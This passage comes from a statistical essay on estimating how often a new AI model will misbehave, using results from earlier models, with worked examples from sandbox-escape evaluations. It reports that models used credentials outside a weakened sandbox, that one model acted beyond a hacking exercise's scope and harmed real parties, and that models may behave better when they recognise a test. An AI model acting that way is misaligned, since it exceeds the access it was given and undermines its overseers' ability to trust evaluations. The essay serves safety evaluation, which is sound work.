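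| Capability | Very little | A similar misbehaviour rate |
| Results on a closely related test | A similar ranking on the target behaviour | A similar ranking on other kinds of misbehaviour |

Experts who give ranges can start from the changes between model generations. The Gemma study and the eight-release study contain seven such changes, and the odds of a successful attack rose or fell by factors of 1.2 to 3.6. A range of about a factor of 2.2 in either direction covers five of the seven, which is close to the two-to-one odds of coverage that the range format asks for. Specific weaknesses need much wider ranges, since the odds for cybercrime fell by a factor of more than 250 between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

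### Ten studies that count as two

The hierarchical model also assumes that the past systems are drawn independently. Models that share training data or base weights may share faults, and studies that use the same grader may share its errors. By the formula used earlier for correlated experts, ten systems whose true rates have a correlation of 0.44 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.44) ≈ 2 independent ones, and a hundred count as about 2.2.

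An analyst who ignores this correlation will set too narrow a prior, because they will overestimate how precisely the studies locate the centre and underestimate how much systems differ. They underestimate the differences because correlated results lie closer together. If the true rates have variance σ² on the logit scale and a correlation of ρ, their observed variance is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose the centre is 5%, σ is 1 and ten large studies have a correlation of 0.44. An analyst who treats them as independent would typically get an interval of 1.1% to 20% for an unrelated new system, whereas the correct interval is 0.5% to 37%.

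For most kinds of misbehaviour, we do not know how strongly versions of the same model family are correlated. In the eight-release study, differences between families account for about 90% of the variance, so two versions of one family have a correlation of about 0.9. Ten versions of one family would then provide about as much information about AI models in general as 1.1 independent models. The commerce study, however, is compatible with a correlation of zero.

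Correlation between studies is useful if the target system comes from the same source as the systems studied. Ten studies of Claude models are a good basis for a prior on the next Claude model but a narrow basis for one on a Qwen model. Analysts can represent this by adding a level to the hierarchical model, so that versions vary around their family's centre and families vary around an overall centre. If there are too few families to estimate the extra variance, analysts can run a simpler check by leaving out one developer at a time and seeing how much the prior changes.

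Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, newer, more accurate models may be less independent than older ones. Both papers measured mistakes in answers, so the correlation between misbehaviour rates could be higher or lower.

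Graders can share errors too. Li and colleagues had graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI classify 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled. Every grader missed the same three of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged the same harmless one. They agreed less on the full collection, where at least one grader flagged 428 emails but all three agreed on only 192 of them. Still, switching to another company's grader may leave the same errors, and averaging over more studies will not remove an error that every grader makes.

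### When a wide prior is still worth having

One defence of the method is that it does not require AI systems to be alike. If past systems differ greatly, the estimated between-study variance will be large, the prior will be wide, and direct tests of the new system will soon outweigh it. Higgins and colleagues argue that the spread of true values matters as much as their average, and that a prediction for a new case may be the most useful result. On this view, a wide prior accurately reflects how little can be learned about the new system from past ones.

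This is a good reply to the objection that AI systems vary, but only if the model detects the variation, which is difficult with three studies and harder still if they are correlated. The interval's width also reflects only the ways past systems differed, so it may not cover a new training method or a targeted fix. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even with intervals that, on average, contain the true value about as often as they should. An average of 95% can combine analyses whose intervals are far too wide with others whose intervals often miss the true value.

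A prior can also avoid overstating what is known and still not be worth convening a panel for. As in the first section, the table gives each prior's value as the number of clean runs that would bring a flat prior to the same 95% upper bound. The priors are bell curves on the logit scale.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 95% range for the odds | Centre 10% | Centre 1% | Centre 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
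| 0.5 | Within a factor of 2.7 | 12 runs | 131 runs | About 1,300 runs |
| 1 | Within a factor of 7 | 6 runs | 58 runs | About 580 runs |
| 2 | Within a factor of 50 | 1 run | 11 runs | About 110 runs |

For a misbehaviour rate near 10%, even a fairly narrow prior provides only as much information as a dozen test runs. Unless each run is very expensive, evaluators should test the model instead of convening an expert panel. For a rare behaviour, though, even a wide prior can replace many runs.

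The value of the ratings is only what they add to a prior that weights every study equally. In the earlier example of three systems that misbehaved in 2%, 10% and 30% of runs, the equally weighted prior is worth about 2 clean runs and the prior with graded weights about 7. The panel saved about five runs, but part of that saving came from the scale problem rather than from the experts' knowledge. If a run costs $200, the ratings were worth at most about $1,000, which would pay for little of eight experts' time.

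The case for an expert panel is strongest when the behaviour is rare and each test is slow or expensive, as in a weeks-long trial of novice gain. A mistaken judgement of exchangeability also does the most harm in these cases, because evaluators will collect too little direct data to correct it.

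## When earlier results are off in one direction

A relevance weight describes how far a past system's true rate may lie from the common centre, but not in which direction. In the hierarchical model, the weight changes the variance of the true logit and leaves its mean unchanged, so an expert who believes the old rate is too high for the new system cannot express that with a weight.

Villner and Bottai state that similar weights for study quality assume either that the analyst has already adjusted for the biases or that the biases average zero. They add that most weighting schemes address flaws in how a study was run. When analysts address mismatches between a study and the target question, they mainly adjust the estimate, whereas relevance ratings use a weight.

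Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, give a formula for the resulting error when an estimate combines old and new data:

estimate = (1 − s) × new rate + s × old rate

Here s is the share of the estimate that comes from the old data. If the old system's true rate is higher than the new system's by Δ, the estimate is too high by s × Δ on average. For example, if the old rate is 39% and the new rate is 3%, the estimate averages 10.2% when s is 0.2 and 6.6% when s is 0.1, which is still more than double the true rate. Discounting the old data reduces the error in proportion to s, but removes it only when s is zero.

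### The sandbox sequence

Three recent Anthropic models show how large such an error can be. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the results, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement. The dates below come from three Anthropic documents published in 2026: the *System Card* for Mythos 5, the *System Card* for Opus 5.5, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

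| Model | Date | Rate | Logit | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 39% | −0.45 | 0.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 3.3% | −3.38 | 0.4 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 3.1% | −3.44 | Target |

Suppose a panel had wanted a prior for Mythos 5.2. It might have rated Mythos 5 at 0.8, as an earlier model of the same line, and Opus 5.5 at 0.4, as a model of a different line. These ratings are invented, and the whole example is an illustration made after the fact. Ignoring sampling error, the centre of the prior is

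μ = (0.8 × −0.45 + 0.4 × −3.38)/1.2 = −1.42

which is a rate of about 19%. The odds are 7.5 times as high as those Anthropic measured. No pair of ratings could have put the centre below 3.3% or above 39%, since a weighted average always lies within the range of the past results. The method therefore cannot predict that a new model will be better, or worse, than all its predecessors.

The 95% plug-in interval runs from 0.4% to 93%. It includes the measured rate, but it includes almost everything else too.

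A panel that gave Mythos 5 a rating of zero would have predicted 3.3%, which is almost exactly right. But it would have been discarding the most similar model because its result looked too high, which is the misuse of ratings described earlier. It would be better to keep the study and record separately why its rate is probably out of date.

### How a published rate can bring about its own change

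Developers measure failures partly to fix them, so they may respond to a high published misbehaviour rate by training against that behaviour. The rate would then be a worse guide to the next model. Hospitals in a medical review may also respond to earlier trials, but an AI developer can retrain the system whose successor the analyst wants to predict.

Anthropic had a public reason to act on this kind of failure. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which it had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 seven weeks later. The incident may have led to the lower sandbox rate, but work already under way or a general change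 in training could also explain it. The behaviour still occurred in the meantime. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1, the model between Mythos 5 and 5.2, exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

A single stage of training can cause a drop this large. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B started with a misbehaviour rate of about 40% to 46%, averaged over murder and data-exfiltration scenarios. The rate fell to 4% after the model was trained on about 10,000 answers reflecting a written philosophy, mixed with about 3,000 of its own answers to ordinary prompts. This cut the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of 16 to 20.

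Later training can also undo the improvement. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on the philosophy first and on ordinary prompts afterwards, and its misbehaviour rate was 41%. How much of the improvement survives depends on the earlier training. Later harmless training undid as much as 88% of the improvement in one published version of the model and 39% in another, though the researchers ran this test only once per version. An expert who knows that a developer has fixed a failure therefore also needs to know what training came after the fix.

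None of this justifies assuming that newer models are generally safer. Across the seven changes of model generation listed in the previous section, the attack success rate fell four times and rose three times. The average change on the logit scale is almost zero, with a 95% interval from a halving of the odds to a doubling. A downward shift is plausible mainly when a failure is well known, the developer wants to remove it, and training can do so. Developers don't train against failures that nobody has measured.

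### When the test changes instead of the model

A rate can also change because evaluators measure it differently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied two sets of grading rules to the same 547,156 model outputs, which gave medical and do-it-yourself advice. The first set labelled advice unsafe if it was potentially dangerous, and 25.4% of the outputs met that standard. The second scored how well aligned each answer was and labelled only very low scores unsafe, which 4.3% of the outputs received. The odds of an unsafe label differ by a factor of 7.6, about the same as the error in the sandbox example.

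The disagreement was almost entirely in one direction. The first set alone flagged 21.3% of the outputs, and the second alone flagged 0.14%. Giving low weights to studies that used the first set would only widen the prior or, because of the scale problem, narrow it, without correcting this error.

De la Fuente and Conmy found similar problems on a smaller scale. One of their graders flagged about twice as many murder cases as it should have, and the size of the error varied between the models they compared. Rates also drifted between test batches. An apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when they measured both in the same session.

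Evaluators can often correct such shifts without asking experts anything. If they still have the old transcripts, they can run the new grader on them. If they can still run the old model, they can put it through the new test and use the difference as a correction:

correction = logit(old model, new test) − logit(old model, old test)

Suppose a model scores 10% on the old test and 20% on the new one. The correction is 0.81 on the logit scale, so another model that scored 3% on the old test gets a corrected rate of 6.5%. This assumes that changing the test shifts every model equally on that scale, which was not true of the grader that flagged too many murders. Testing two or three old models would show whether the assumption is reasonable.

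Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, because no earlier measurement shows how models behave when they don't suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which investigators looked for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. They linked such signs to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

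A rough calculation can bound the effect on the sandbox result. Suppose a model never misbehaves in runs where awareness of being tested shapes its choices, and that awareness has no effect in the rest. If awareness shapes its choices in 43% of runs, as in the audit, a measured rate of 3.1% implies a rate without awareness of 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4%. To hide an unchanged rate of 39%, awareness would have to suppress the behaviour in 92% of runs. The audit figure is far lower, but the sandbox scenarios may have been easier to recognise as tests than the audit's. Correcting for awareness would raise the expected rate in a prior about real use, while accounting for training against a known failure would lower it.

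### Moving the estimate as well as widening it

When experts have a reason to think that an old result is too high or too low, the most direct remedy is to ask them by how much. In the 2009 method of Turner and colleagues, assessors judge both the size and the direction of each bias. The analyst then moves the study's estimate and adds the uncertainty about the move to its variance. On the logit scale:

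adjusted estimate = y_m − b_m

variance around μ = s_m² + σb² + v_m

As before, y_m is the study's logit and s_m² is its sampling variance. The bias b_m is the expert's best estimate of how far the old result exceeds what the target system would show, and v_m is the variance of that estimate. If b_m is zero, the adjustment widens the distribution without shifting it, as a relevance weight does.

Experts can give b_m and v_m in the range format described earlier. Suppose an expert thinks the odds of the failure are probably 2 to 20 times higher for Mythos 5 than for its successor, because Anthropic will have trained against the failure. The expert sees no reason to expect a shift from Opus 5.5 in either direction.

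| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 39% | 3.3% |
| Old odds divided by new odds, probable range | 2 to 20 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Bias, b | 1.84 | 0 |
| Added variance, v | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| Adjusted rate | 9.2% | 3.3% |

With σb fixed at 1, the prior for Mythos 5.2 is centred at 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 44%. With the same variances but no shift, the centre would be 9.5%. The range of 2 to 20 comes from hindsight, so the example shows how the adjustment works but doesn't show that an expert would have chosen that range in October.

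This remedy needs experts who can justify a direction. It also gives them more influence than a rating does, because they can move the centre outside the range of the past results. A developer's employees may sincerely believe they have fixed a problem, and their value of b will lower the rate on which the release decision depends. Villner and Bottai warn that if experts are wrong about a bias, the adjusted summary will include their mistake. Analysts should therefore report the prior with and without any shift that makes the system look safer.

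Errors in b are also unlikely to be independent. If ten past studies all come before the same change in training, one wrong guess about that change affects all ten. Suppose the uncertainty about the shift has a standard deviation of 1.19, as for Mythos 5 above. An analyst who treats the ten errors as independent will calculate that they add only 0.38 to the uncertainty about the centre, when they actually add 1.19 however many studies there are.

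Data can sometimes replace the guess. Villner and Bottai describe medical reviews in which O'Rourke and colleagues corrected observational studies because separate research had found that the median one overstated the treatment effect by 30%. They also describe a method by Welton and colleagues that uses a large collection of earlier reviews to estimate the average bias of a type of study and how much that bias varies. AI evaluators could collect pairs of results for the same behaviour, one from before a developer published a high rate and one from after. The average change in logit would estimate b, and the spread of the changes would estimate v. The seven generation changes are too few for this, and they are too general because none was selected on the basis that the developer knew about a specific failure.

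### Fitting a trend

If rates have been rising or falling steadily, the analyst can replace the common centre with a line:

true logit for study m ~ Normal(α + β x_m, σ²)

where x_m might be the release date or a capability score. The prior for the new system is then centred on α + β x_new. Medical researchers call this meta-regression, and publication year is one of the standard choices for x. Unlike a weighted average, the line can give a prediction outside the range of the past results.

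The sandbox sequence also shows the danger of extrapolating. A line through Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 falls by 2.93 on the logit scale in 105 days. Extending it by another 48 days gives a predicted rate of 0.9% for Mythos 5.2.

| Method | Predicted rate for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Weighted average with the invented ratings | 19% |
| Average after the invented bias adjustment | 4.9% |
| Most recent result only | 3.3% |
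| Straight line through the two dates | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's measurement | 3.1% |

The weighted average is too high because it doesn't account for the fall, and the line is too low because extending it means assuming that the fall will continue. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too low is the worse error. A fix often produces one large drop and little improvement after that, and two points aren't enough to tell a single drop from a steady decline. A line also fits any two points exactly, so the fit gives no estimate of σ.

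With more releases a trend becomes estimable, but predicting beyond the last one remains expensive. For n past systems with negligible sampling error, the variance of the prediction is

σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x_new − x̄)²/Σ(x_m − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average of the past x values. With five equally spaced releases, the interval for the sixth is about half again as wide as the interval from a simple average with the same scatter. A line is worth this cost only if it removes much of the scatter.

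Capability is a poor choice for x because it is only weakly linked to misalignment. Villner and Bottai also caution that a pattern across studies need not hold within any of them. For example, misbehaviour could fall with release date across the industry because safer developers have published more recently, even while each developer's own models get worse.

The new model's result on a related test may be a better guide than its date. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five small open models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as cooking. After a transformation similar to the logit, the two rates followed roughly the same line in every model. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth with a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. R² was below 0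 in 7 of 50 cases.

This method could capture a shift in either direction, because a developer's fix would probably lower the related rate too. But it requires some direct testing of the new model, and the evidence for it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A fix aimed narrowly at the published test could also break the relationship between the two rates.

### Letting new data overrule the past

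Sometimes nobody knows the direction of the error before testing begins. The analyst can then mix the prior from past studies with a vague one:

prior(p) = (1 − ε) × past prior(p) + ε × vague prior(p)

Here ε is the probability that the past studies are a poor guide. Kimura and Tamano list such robust mixtures among the main ways of borrowing from earlier trials. After the new tests, the weight on the vague part becomes

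ε_new = ε m_v / (ε m_v + (1 − ε) m_p)

where m_p and m_v are the probabilities of the observed data under the past and vague priors. If the new results surprise the past prior much more than the vague one, the mixture shifts towards the vague part, and the new data then largely determine the answer.

Suppose an analyst turns the 19% from the sandbox example into a Beta(19, 81) prior, as if it came from 100 runs, and the new model then misbehaves in 3 of 100 test runs. Under this prior, the probability of misbehavior in three or fewer runs is about 1 in 5,000. A result this unlikely under the prior is called a prior-data conflict. Updating the prior anyway gives an estimated rate of 11%, which neither the old studies nor the new data support.

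Suppose the analyst had given a flat prior 10% of the weight. The observed result has a probability of 0.015% under the past prior and 0.99% under the flat prior, so the flat prior's weight rises from 10% to 88% and the estimated rate becomes 4.8%. If there had been 19 failures instead, the flat prior's weight would have fallen below 2%, and the analyst would have kept nearly all the benefit of the past studies.

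The protection is weaker when the prior from past studies is too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. For example, we can add a vague part with 20% of the weight to the Beta(1, 99) prior from the first section, which has a mean of 1%. The table shows the vague part's weight after 50 runs.

| Failures in 50 runs | Vague part Beta(1, 1), mean 50% | Vague part Beta(1, 9), mean 10% |
|---|---|---|
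| 0 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 66% | 87% |

Three failures in 50 runs is a rate of 6%, six times the past prior's mean, yet the weight on the flat part of the mixture falls slightly. A flat prior spreads its probability over every rate up to 100%, so it also gives three failures a low probability. Replacing the flat part with a prior centred on worrying but plausible rates makes the mixture react much sooner. With no failures, both mixtures move towards the past prior even if it is too low, so a mixture cannot protect against a low prior until failures appear.

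Villner and Bottai describe a related mixture model by Verde, in which each past study's true value has some probability of coming from a shifted distribution with extra variance. The analyst doesn't have to say which studies are biased or by how much, but the model must assume that the biased ones share an average shift. With three studies, it could not estimate that shift reliably.

All these mixtures give earlier results less weight when new data disagrees with them. This is appropriate if the developer fixed the failure, but not if the new grader misses failures or the model recognised the test. An analyst who finds such a disagreement should check the new measurement before accepting the updated estimate, for example by running an old model through the new test.

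### Taking the worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a single prior. The analyst states a few constraints that any reasonable prior should satisfy, then reports the lowest confidence in safety that any of those priors gives. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a driverless car that has a clean record in winter and will now drive in summer. Let X_A and X_B be its unknown failure probabilities per traffic scenario in winter and summer. Their constraints are:

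- Pr(X_A ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
- Pr(X_B ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = 0.9

The third constraint expresses a direction without a size: summer is probably no worse than winter. They motivate the 90% with weather and traffic conditions, since 14% of scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer. The result is

C = the minimum, over all priors that meet the constraints, of Pr(X_B ≤ 0.001 | n_A and n_B clean scenarios)

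The reported confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios is 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The reported bounds appear to be too high for these constraints. The following prior meets all three:

| Share of the prior | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
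| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | Just over 0.1% |
| 10% | Just over 0.1% | Just over 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |

With 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, it gives a confidence of 84.7%, compared with 82.7% with no winter evidence. The winter evidence adds about two percentage points instead of five. With 5,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence falls to 83.5%, because a long clean winter record favours the second row, in which winter is perfectly safe and summer is not. Under worst-case reasoning, more clean evidence from the old setting can therefore lower confidence in the new one.

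The approach suits a regulator who distrusts the analyst's choice of prior, but someone must still defend the constraints. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the car doesn't change and leave software updates to future work. For a new AI model, the crucial constraint would be that it is no worse than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded less often in only four of the seven generation changes. Being 90% confident in that constraint would require specific evidence about the new model's training. The constraint would also help little if the predecessor had done badly. A model no worse than Mythos 5 could still have an attack success rate of 39%.

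A simpler method is to assume that the old rate is too low by at most ρ. If old data make up a share s of the estimate, the analyst adds s × ρ to the upper bound. Kimura and Tamano derive a correction of this kind for clinical trials. Suppose half of an estimate comes from old data, its upper bound is 1.8%, and the release rule requires an upper bound below 3%. The estimate still meets the rule unless the old rate was too low by at least 2.4 percentage points. No data can determine ρ before testing, but experts can more easily discuss whether a gap of 2.4 points is plausible than choose a worst-case prior.

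### Argument by analogy

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide safety cases into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them, which can include arguments by analogy. A prior from past studies is an argument by analogy in numerical form. The evidence is the rates at which earlier systems misbehaved, the claim is about the new system's rate, and the argument connecting them is that the systems are alike in relevant ways.

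Developers already use such arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models' behaviour is very unlikely, and supports this with four claims. One is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The others concern adversarially designed training, the specific training processes used, and an assessment of the models themselves. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including sudden changes with scale and models being more aware of tests than Anthropic believes. Anthropic doesn't attach a numerical weight to the evidence from earlier models.

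Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators who have no reliable standard for correct behaviour often infer safety from a comparison, such as "no worse than baseline". They note that the baseline may never have passed a formal safety assessment. If the baseline is unsafe, evaluators could be right that a new system resembles it and still wrongly conclude that the new system is safe.

People usually challenge an analogy by pointing to a difference, and many differences are likely to push the rate in a particular direction. A safety case can list each difference with its likely effect on the rate and the evidence for that effect. For the coding assistant from earlier sections, the list might include new training against deleting records, which should lower the rate; wider access to files, which should raise it; and a switch to another programming language, which has no known direction of effect.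 The first two belong in the bias term, and the third belongs in the relevance weight.
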